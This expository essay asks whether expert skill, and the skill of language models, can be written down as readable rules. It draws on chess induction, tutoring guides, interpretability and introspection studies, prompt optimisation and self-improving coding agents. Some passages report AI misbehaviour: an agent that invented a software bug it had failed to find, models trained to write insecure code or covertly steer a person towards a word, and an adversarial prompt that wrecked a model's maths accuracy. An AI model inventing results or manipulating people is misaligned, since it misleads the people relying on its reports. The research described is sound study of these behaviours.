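Induced rules can be completely explicit and still be incomprehensible. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan used induction to derive rules for a chess ending with king and rook against king and knight. The program had to decide whether the side with the knight was about to lose it or be checkmated. Masters could take up to half a minute to judge such a position, and occasionally got it wrong.

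Quinlan worked out 49 features that might matter and gave the program 715 examples. It produced a decision tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write himself, which had taken him months. But when Michie's group showed the tree to a chess master, he could not understand any part of it.

A program could read and edit such a tree, so the tree is an explicit representation by the definition used here. However, the program might still be unable to work out what to edit. It could identify a branch that tests the distance between two pieces, but without a concept such as a trapped knight, it might be unable to determine why the test is there.

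Alen Shapiro found a way to make such rules readable. He studied 209,718 positions in which White has a king and a pawn about to become a queen, and Black has a king and rook. Ordinary induction produced a tree with 83 nodes that people could not use. Shapiro then built a second version with a chess master, roughly as follows:

1. The master looked at a position and said what he would need to know to judge it, such as whether Black could delay the pawn.
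2. He looked at more positions and added to the list until it settled down.
3. He could not say how to combine the items on the list into a judgement, so the computer induced a rule from examples.
4. If an item was itself complicated, such as whether Black had a way to delay the pawn, they treated it as a new concept and went through the same steps.

The result had four levels and eight intermediate concepts, all named by the master. Its top rule fits in a few lines of English. White wins if he can safely capture the rook, or if none of a short list of obstacles is present. One such obstacle is a black piece controlling the square where the pawn will become a queen.

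The chess masters Shapiro consulted had thought nobody could ever write such a description. Endgame specialists who questioned the finished system felt it understood these positions better than they did. The masters may well have been right that no person could have written the description alone, but they were wrong if they meant that the knowledge could not be written as readable rules.

A master spent a long time helping to describe only a very small part of chess, positions with four pieces on the board and a pawn on one particular square. This does not show that anyone could describe a master's whole skill in the same way, or that the description would be short enough to read.

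### Telling people where to look

Some skills seem mysterious because the expert does not know what she is looking at. Poultry farms employ people to sort chicks by sex on the day they hatch. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) note in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* that experts can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. The skill had a reputation for taking years to learn.

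Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that chick sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. One told a colleague about a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Biederman and Shiffrar showed novices 18 photographs of the relevant part of the chick. Those who received detailed instructions about what to look for became significantly better, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*. So a person can describe to a beginner at least some of what the experts see.

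The instructions may leave out some of what the experts know. Judging a photograph at leisure is easier than holding a live chick, finding the right spot and deciding in half a second. An expert may also rely on other cues for unusual chicks. Someone who knows where to look still has to practise, just as a high jumper who has learnt about the Fosbury flop still has to practise it.

### Advice from tutors' answers

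Language models offer another way to get rules from examples, since they can describe a pattern in ordinary sentences. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing collection of online conversations between tutors and children in the first five grades. Each extract ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Researchers on an earlier project had asked expert teachers how they would have replied instead, and had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide.

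Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 320 of these conversations with both replies and asked it to extract the expert teachers' way of thinking as a series of steps. They also had it write one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps, like the experts' guide.

In their first study, GPT-4o used each guide to answer children's mistakes in 122 other conversations. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded. The answers scored 0.72 points higher with the free-form guide from conversations than with no guide, and 0.47 points higher with the experts' guide. The difference of about 0.25 points between the two guides was small but statistically significant.

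The second study, which tested people, is more relevant to whether a description can pass on a skill. The researchers published their plan in advance and recruited five groups of 100 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. Dropping people who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check left 85 to 99 in each group. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies, then answered five children's mistakes. The researchers compared each answer with an expert's answer to the same mistake, using only the ratings for usefulness and caring.

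| Guidance | People | Average number of points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three-step guide from conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's free-form guide from conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

The novices with the free-form guide scored slightly above the experts, though the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.61 points below the experts to 0.78 above, so the result does not establish that these novices had become as good as experts. They did score significantly higher than each of the other groups, including the group with the experts' guide, which they beat by 0.52 points.

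Most of that advantage came from sounding more caring. The free-form guide beat the experts' guide by 0.82 points on caring, but the difference in usefulness was not significant. The free-form guide told people to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and to end with encouragement. The experts' guide also mentioned encouragement, but as one of ten possible strategies, so the experts had put this part of their skill into words. The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because GPT-4o may have helped mainly by turning the experts' advice into an instruction that novices could easily follow.

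GPT-4o also did not need expert tutors for general advice, such as encouraging children. When the researchers replaced its guide with general teaching tips from two university websites, its answers scored about as well overall but 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness. The drop in usefulness is the better evidence that the conversations contributed something specific to teaching mathematics, although the researchers did not give these tips to the novices.

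The scores may also be biased, because GPT-4o both wrote the guides and rated the answers, so it might have favoured answers that followed its own advice. To check, eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 answers without knowing where they came from. The rank correlation between their overall ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71, where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order. It was 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness. Another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, gave broadly similar results when it rated the answers from both studies.

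These checks make it unlikely that the result is only a quirk of GPT-4o. But 40 answers are too few to show whether people would have ranked the guides in the same order. People and GPT-4o also agreed less on the rating that matters most for teaching. No child read the new answers, so nobody knows which guide would have helped children learn more.

Cho and colleagues also tested how many conversations GPT-4o needed. The resulting answers were inconsistent and no better than the experts' with one to three conversations, but consistently better with many more. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o was learning how experts decide and not just copying their style, but a model could also copy a style more reliably after seeing more of it.

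Newer models may not have needed the conversations. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, they found no significant difference between the three kinds of guide the models wrote. The much weaker Claude 3 Haiku could not write a guide that improved its answers.

### What a description adds

A learner can benefit from a better representation of its task without having readable rules. Michie described a program that learnt to recognise illegal chess positions with two kings and a rook. It received six numbers, the row and column of each piece, and after 700 examples it was right 67% of the time, the same as if it had called every position legal. Michie and a colleague then added the 15 differences between pairs of these numbers, and the same learning method got about 98% of new positions right.

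The differences help because they correspond to the rules of chess. Two pieces are in the same column if the difference between their column numbers is 0, and two kings are too close if their rows and columns each differ by at most 1. The program's representation and performance had improved, but the resulting trees were large and unreadable, so nobody had a description of the skill.

In another case, people used readable rules to improve on what a program had learnt. Chemists wanted to predict which of a group of drugs would be more active. A program studied 55 drugs and produced 59 rules, and people combined the most common features of these into seven rules. The seven rules were right about 85% of the time, while learning programs working alone were right about 67% of the time. People could do this only because they could see what the 59 rules had in common. The 85% figure may be too high,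 though, if they could see the test cases when they chose the seven.

An explicit rule can also suggest an experiment. Suppose a bakery's oven controller learns by trial and error to bake for longer on humid days. A metalevel examines its settings and states the rule "If the air is humid, bake for five more minutes." It then finds from the staff rota that an apprentice made the dough on nearly every humid day. The dough may need longer because the apprentice adds too much water, not because of the weather. The metalevel can propose a test with the usual baker on a humid day. Trial and error might eventually have separated the two causes, but only after the right days happened to occur.

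Writing down the rule does not by itself change the controller, which keeps using its existing settings. Somebody has to connect the rule to the controller, as with the descriptions of Lisp written in Lisp.

Replacing the skill with the rules is often a bad idea. Suppose a learned skill gets 95 cases out of 100 right, and the rules agree with it on 90. If the skill is right in all ten cases where they disagree, the rules get only 85 right. At best, the rules correct all five of the skill's mistakes but get the other five disagreements wrong, so they also score 95. To beat the skill, the rules would have to agree with it on more than 90 cases.

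It makes more sense to keep the skill and use the rules only where there is independent evidence that they are better. The metalevel could override the oven controller on humid days or give it extra practice on them. Michie favoured a similar division for physical skills, in which a higher level would set goals and monitor results while the learned skill did the rest.

The source of the examples also limits the improvement. One of Michie's students built a program to forecast the Dow Jones share index. He trained it once on a professional forecaster's past predictions and once on the index's actual movements. Michie expected the second method to do better in general. Rules that describe a forecaster's predictions will include his habitual mistakes, which can be identified only from the actual outcomes.

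### Could anyone write down the whole skill?

All these cases recovered useful rules, but none recovered an expert's whole skill. Some writers think that this is impossible in principle. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers an argument for this about large language models, which he extends to human skill:

1. Suppose that a set of readable rules could completely describe what a language model does.
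2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. But expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no set of readable rules can completely describe what a language model does.

The argument fails at the third step. The second step assumes an expert system that does everything the language model does. The expert systems people have built were weaker than language models, but that doesn't show such a system is impossible. Many of those expert systems also got their rules from interviews, and in the soybean study the interviews were a large part of the problem.

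Explicit rules can capture some of what is valuable in a skill even if they miss part of it. The rules induced for diagnosing soybean diseases ranked the right disease first in 97.6% of cases, though they may have left out something that pathologists know.

Cheng argues separately that if-then rules, however many there are, cannot capture a skill whose variables continuously affect one another. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox with effortless skill in the Zhuangzi, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones at that point, which depends on how deep the knife has gone, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist.

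Mathematics can describe such variables, though. As a toy example, suppose that the best angle, a, is 10 degrees plus twice the depth of the cut in centimetres, d, and that the best depth is a quarter of the angle. Each depends on the other:

a = 10 + 2d and d = a/4

Both equations hold only at an angle of 20 degrees and a depth of 5 centimetres. Real carving would need far more equations, perhaps too many for anyone to understand. But then the obstacle would be the length of the description, which Cheng says is not the real problem. He claims that the obstacle is one of principle, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case.

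Cheng's appeal to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky is more promising. By Cheng's account, Smolensky argued in 1988 that intuition works like a network in which each unit's activity depends on that of all the others, so it has no complete description in symbols. If that is right, "This king is weak" might be roughly true of what a chess player's brain is doing but never exactly true, because nothing in the brain corresponds precisely to a weak king. A list of the network's units and connections could still describe it exactly, but wouldn't help a chess player.

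Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model it explains must go wrong on some inputs. Both ideas suggest that a readable description of a complicated skill will be incomplete. But we can't infer from either whether the errors will matter or how often they will occur, which could be in one case in a million or in every other case.

Cheng's further objection to a program that tries to explain itself is that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. But the theorem shows only that, for any consistent system of rules that covers ordinary arithmetic, there are true statements the system cannot prove. A program may therefore be unable to prove certain things about itself, but it can still store a complete copy of its own code. It can also collect examples of its behaviour and induce rules from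 them, and so detect, for example, that it keeps misdiagnosing overwatered plants.

A program is in some ways better suited to this kind of study than Michie's experts. It can run a copy of itself on a million invented cases overnight and record every answer, far more cases than a soybean pathologist could diagnose. Like the houseplant program, it would still need outside results to tell which answers were wrong, but it could correct some of its mistakes without describing its whole skill.

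## Can language models describe their own skills?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Like other neural networks, its skill is stored in its weights, but it can also answer questions about itself. Researchers can therefore ask a model how it does something, look inside it while it does so, and check whether its explanation matches what they observe.

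### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features influenced which others. In simplified form, the model reaches its answer like this:

1. One route works roughly. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gets a total near 92.
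2. At the same time, another route works on the last digits. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gets a total ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is a correct method that children learn at school, but the researchers found that the model had used the same two routes as before.

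The researchers explained the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds by how it learns. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through adjustments to its weights, so the two need not agree. The Dreyfus brothers thought that experts gave engineers similar answers, reciting the rules they had learnt as students. With the model, researchers could check the answer against the computation.

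The tracing recovers only part of what happens inside the network, so it could have missed something. Studies of other models describe the mechanism differently, but they don't find the schoolbook method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating this helix, much as adding five hours to nine o'clock turns the hour hand to two.

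A language model that writes a sum from left to right needs to know whether the digits further right will produce a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one digit ahead. This is not enough for 147 + 255. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit of the answer is 3 or 4 depending on the units, which are two digits away. Looking one digit ahead works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more, because the carries become more complicated.

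A metalevel that relied on the model's own description would not predict this failure, because someone who carries correctly can add a column of five numbers almost as reliably as a column of two.

### How to check a self-report

One test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might predict whether the next animal it added to a list would begin with a vowel. The researchers also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it predict what the first model would do. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information that was not in the records. Its predictions also changed when the researchers changed its behaviour.

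However, a model could pass this test by silently choosing an animal and checking its first letter. It would know what it was going to do without knowing how it chose.

Other results are less favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgements about sentences, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged self-knowledge "mixed".

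Researchers can also change something inside a model and see whether its report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey does this with a method called concept injection. The researcher records the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model notices anything. When the injected pattern was for writing in capital letters, the model sometimes reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The paper warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion, and that injection puts models in a situation unlike any in their training or normal use.

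*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** the report describes the internal state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the report depends on that state, so changing the state would change the report.
- **Internality:** the model does not work out its state by reading what it has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the report comes from a representation of the state itself, instead of translating the state directly into words.

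Claude's account of how it adds numbers fails the first condition. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because if a model says "lightning" after a pattern for "lightning" is injected, the injection may simply have made that word more likely.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before the second, so the transcript was the same with or without the injection and offered no clues. Under some prompts, the model's answers still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The paper claims only that the injected pattern persists and that later processing uses it to answer, which does not require the model to represent its own state.

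In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an internal state corresponding to pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. But the model did not report the state more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Asking while the state was present made no difference. This shows that information can affect what a model does, and be available where it forms its answer, without appearing in its report. The result does not contradict the successful injections, because it concerns a particular kind of state and other models may behave differently.

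### Habits that models can name

Models do better when they have to name a general tendency. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way without ever training them to describe that behaviour, and found that the models could describe it anyway. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran their own experiments in three of the same settings:

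- A model learnt to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. They then asked questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety.
- A model learnt to write insecure code. They asked whether its code was secure.
- A model learnt to steer a conversation so that the other person would say "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself. They asked which word it wanted the person to say, sometimes giving it ten to choose from.

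The researchers trained the models by adding an adapter, a small set of new numbers that alters the existing weights. For a layer with a million weights (1,000 inputs by 1,000 outputs), the smallest adapter has 2,000 numbers. They also tried adding the same pattern to the model's internal activity for every input. The table shows how often the models' answers correctly described the behaviour. The result for the smallest adapter is from whichever layer worked best.

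| Behaviour | Smallest adapter, one layer | Larger adapter, all layers | One fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Eliciting "ring" | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Eliciting "spring" | 56% | 68% | 61% |

A model that guesses between "risk" and "safety" will be right half the time, so these figures need a comparison. Bozoukov and colleagues do not list scores for the untrained models, but they did try each fixed pattern in the wrong setting. Patterns for risky choices produced the insecure-code answers only 18% to 22% of the time, and patterns for insecure code produced the risky-choice answers 10% or 11% of the time. The high scores therefore probably don't reflect how the models usually answer.

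The success of the fixed patterns suggests that training may push the model towards "risky" in general, which affects both its choices and the words it uses about itself. The model could then describe its choices correctly without examining them. Bozoukov and colleagues similarly suggest that models may adopt a different "self-aware" persona in each setting, without any unified awareness of themselves.

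The questions were also about what the model did, not how it did it. A model that names "ring" has identified its goal, but steering someone towards the word takes skill, and nobody asked how the model chose its remarks. The surgeons who taught colonoscopy likewise found it easier to say what to do at each step than how to do it.

### Information that a model uses but does not report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words. If researchers slightly strengthen a pattern in the middle of the network, the change passes through the later layers and makes some tokens more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

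J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

A network's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, and J is a table of the average effect, across many contexts, of each number at one layer on each number at the last. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final activity into tokens gives one pattern for each token. A representation counts as verbalizable if it tends to lead to a particular token across many contexts, so the averaging removes patterns that produce the token in only one context. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens and call whatever can be built from a few of these patterns the J-space.

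The lens picks out patterns by their effect on words, so these patterns are guaranteed to have some connection with what the model reports. A better test is whether the rest of the model's activity can produce the same report without them. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

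They then recorded the model's fuller representation of each concept and split it into two parts. The part in the J-space accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remaining part at the same strength.

Some skills do not depend on the J-space even when they use the same information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

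In another experiment, the model read passages whose lines all had roughly the same width. The researchers replaced any pattern for a number in the forties with one for a number in the sixties. The table shows the result for one passage.

| Task | Number patterns in the J-space | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | A line break in about the right place | The same line break |
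| Give the number of characters in a line | Present | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Present in more places | F | S |

The results were similar across 11 passages. The model needs some representation of line width to break its lines correctly, but the width enters the J-space only when a question requires it. A model may therefore be able to report information it was using a moment earlier without reporting it, although it reports only the number and not how it counted.

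The same limit appears in arithmetic. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. These are the results of each step, but they do not explain how the model got from 4 + 17 to 21.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Variation measures the size of a signal, not how much it contributes to processing, so this figure does not show that 90% of the processing lies outside the J-space. The model may also be able to report some of what lies outside it. The lens recognises only concepts with a single-token name, and the researchers expect that it misses some of what the model can report.

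When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position over a wide band of layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. According to Anthropic, most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and using correct grammar, does not involve the J-space.

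The main experiments used Anthropic's own models. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but this is far from an independent replication of the full study.

### Teaching a model to explain itself

A model may describe itself poorly only because of what its training rewarded. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training models to predict how changes to their input or internal activity would affect their output. Researchers can grade each prediction by making the change and recording the output.

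In one task, researchers removed part of the input and asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe the effect on its own output. It was exactly right 8.1% of the time before training and 63.8% after. When they trained it to describe the effects on another model, Qwen3-8B, it was right 58.1% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the model explaining itself. The remaining difference of 5.7 percentage points might reflect some privileged access Llama has to its own workings, or Qwen's outputs might be harder to predict.

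The pain experiments also showed that a model that did not report its pain state when asked could learn through training to name it without error. The same approach might teach a model to describe how it actually adds, but researchers would first have to trace its method on enough sums to check its descriptions.

Training a model's statements about itself can change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 records of unfinished tasks and trained it on what to say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interrupting, asking it to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 meant admitting the invention and 1 meant presenting the bug as real.

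The training had also made words such as "honest" and "ethical" more active in the J-space. When the researchers suppressed 176 such patterns, the score rose again to 0.22. The model's reflections and its behaviour therefore seem to share representations, so changing one can change the other. Smith had to build a similar connection into 3-Lisp. But the experiment was about honesty, so it gives little reason to think that teaching a model a better description of addition would change how it adds.

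### Opaque or tacit?

People often call the knowledge in a neural network tacit because nobody can read its weights. The philosopher Céline Budding uses a more demanding definition from Martin Davies (1990), on which tacit knowledge consists of implicitly represented rules or structures that affect what a system does. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can meet three conditions for having it, although Davies denied that neural networks could:

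- **Semantic description:** we can describe the system's states by what they mean.
- **Syntactic structure:** the states that carry those meanings also have a form that determines what they cause.
- **Causal systematicity:** where the system's behaviour follows a pattern, a common internal cause explains the cases that fit it.

Two programs could translate the same 100 sentences, formed from ten names and ten verbs, in different ways. One stores 100 separate translations, and the other has a component for each name and each verb, 20 in all. They perform identically, but damaging the first program's stored translation of "Anna sings" affects only that sentence, while damaging the second program's component for "Anna" affects all ten sentences about her. Only the second program has a structure that corresponds to knowing what "Anna" means.

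This shows why opacity differs from tacit knowledge. Encrypting the first program's list would make it unreadable, but it would still be a list. A network with random weights is also opaque, and it has no skill at all. Conversely, researchers can uncover the structure of a skill without making the model able to describe it. Budding's thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, treats opacity as the reason it is hard to judge what knowledge these models have.

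The addition example offers some evidence for causal systematicity, because one component affects tasks whose text looks quite different. The feature that combines a 6 with a 9 is active in ordinary sums, and also when the model predicts the time at which an astronomical observation ended or the year of a journal article. In one citation, the model had to complete the date of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting point of 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one that combines two 9s, the model predicted 1998.

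This is evidence about one component of one skill. In *Investigating LLMs internal processing through tacit knowledge*, Budding calls the evidence for language models in general preliminary. A system can also meet Davies's definition of tacit knowledge even if it can state what it knows. To show that a skill is also tacit in the ordinary sense, researchers must compare how the model performs it with how the model describes it, as they did for addition.

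### What a metalevel could learn from asking

Suppose a language model checks invoices and sometimes gets the total wrong. Its metalevel can question it, test it and give it new instructions. The model's answers might show which subtotals it had reached, or that it tends to accept a supplier's figures. The metalevel would still have to check these answers against the model's behaviour, since a model can describe some of its habits accurately but make up others.

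At present, the metalevel could not rely on the model's own account of how it adds. If the model described carrying, the metalevel might look for forgotten carries when the real fault was in the rough estimate. To find that fault, it would have to record the model's activity, change a feature, and measure how the total changes, as the researchers did. A program with access to its own weights could in principle use these tools on itself, but it would be studying itself from the outside, and current tools recover only part of the computation.

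The model's false account of its addition could still be useful as an instruction. The model can follow the schoolbook method if it writes down each digit and carry, then reads them when working out the next digit. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space content harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The metalevel might therefore improve the model's addition by instructing it to write out its steps, even if the metalevel never learns how the model adds without them.

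## What do today's self-improving systems change?

Some systems change a language model's instructions but not its weights, for example by telling it to write out each step of a sum. Others rewrite the code that connects a model to its tools, produce material to train it on, or adjust its weights according to a score. How much a system has to put into words depends on which of these it changes.

| What the system edits | What it has to write down | What it can leave undescribed |
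|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Advice about the task | How the model follows the advice |
| Code around the model | Tools and the order of work | How the model solves a problem with them |
| Training data or rewards | Examples, or a way to score answers | What the model learns from them |
| Weights, directly from scores | Nothing about the task | The whole skill |

These overlap, since new training data has no effect until training changes the weights.

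### Instructions revised from mistakes

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a program that improves a model's prompt, the written instructions it receives with each task. One test used questions that take two searches to answer. The original prompt for the second search just told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of what the first search had found. GEPA improves a prompt like this:

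1. It picks a prompt from its collection and has the model attempt a few tasks with it.
2. It records each attempt, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score rises, the prompt joins the collection and gets a fuller test.

The prompt GEPA eventually wrote for the second search was mostly advice on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

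Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Task | Original score | After reinforcement learning | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several searches | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
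| Checking claims against sources | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Getting help without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA did better than reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, using between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts while reinforcement learning used 24,000. But GEPA could also read the written feedback, while reinforcement learning received only a score. The comparison shows that explanations of failure are useful, but not how much of the gain came from reflecting on them. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, perhaps because advice helps less there. But the exam has only 30 problems, so a six-point difference is about two problems.

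GEPA improves a program by adding to its written instructions, much as we would expect from the argument about articulated competence. However, the prompts describe the task more than the model. Agrawal and colleagues gave the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B to a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on knowledge specific to GPT-4.1 Mini.

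A prompt can also have a large effect that its content does not explain. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that made GPT-5 Mini worse at AIME problems. The resulting prompt included trivia, such as that honey never spoils, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its answers, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling in a number. This would be hard to predict from a description of how to do mathematics, and GEPA found it by trying prompts and scoring the results.

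### Notes that nobody tested

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied written advice for agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools and work through a task. Many agents can open folders of notes, known as skills, that explain how to do a type of job and sometimes include scripts. The study collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and office work, with automatic tests of the results. Across 18 combinations of model and software, notes supplied by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

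For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own notes, which a fresh session then used to do the task.

| Agent | No notes | Notes from people | The model's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The models did worse with their own notes than with none, but when Li and colleagues examined individual runs, they found causes other than a model's inability to write down what it knows how to do. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the notes, so something in the procedure other than their content probably lowered the score.

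Claude Code wrote the notes and did the task within the same trial. In one case, it found a correct answer while preparing the notes but never submitted it, because it was still writing them when the trial ended. In another, it stressed in the notes that a scan's measurements were in millimetres, and its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. This second example is debatable, because the researchers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

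The size of the loss is uncertain too. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports that in an earlier version of SkillsBench the models' own notes lowered their scores by only 1.3 points on average. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) says that the tasks have changed since then, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Still, the models' notes did not help on average in either version.

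One likely reason is that the models got no feedback on whether their notes worked. SkillsBench told them to write the notes without solving the task, and did not use scores to decide which notes to keep. GEPA also relied on a model's written advice, but discarded any that did not raise the score. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they can't establish that testing makes the difference. Researchers could check this by letting the SkillsBench models revise their notes after seeing how an agent performed with them.

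The notes from people often supplied a fact that any specialist could have stated. In one task, agents had to use flow measurements to identify rivers at risk of flooding. Their pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% when the notes included the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses. The agents could do the calculation once they knew which one to do. The notes closed only the part of the expert gap that experts can easily put into words.

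More advice was not always better. Notes of standard length raised pass rates by 21.5 points, but the longest notes, which just five tasks had, raised them by only 0.7. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents also benefited less when they had to decide which notes to open, and even less when irrelevant notes were mixed in. Ryle's chess player had similar difficulty applying his maxims.

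### New code around an unchanged model

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved the change was an improvement. Practical systems cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on tests instead, just as PRODIGY had to use tests to judge the value of its rules.

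Their program began with one coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round worked like this:

1. The program chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent looked through records of its attempts at coding tasks and proposed a new feature for itself.
3. It added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
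4. The program tested the new agent and archived it if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models inside the agents did not change. The agents had learnt to view part of a file, replace a particular piece of text, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best one.

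To make these changes, an agent had to describe a tool it lacked, but not how its model finds a fault in a program. The better tools let the model do more with a skill it already had. They also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% in the original agent and 59.5% in the improved one. Editing only the exposed part of a system can therefore greatly improve its results, even when most of the skill lies elsewhere.

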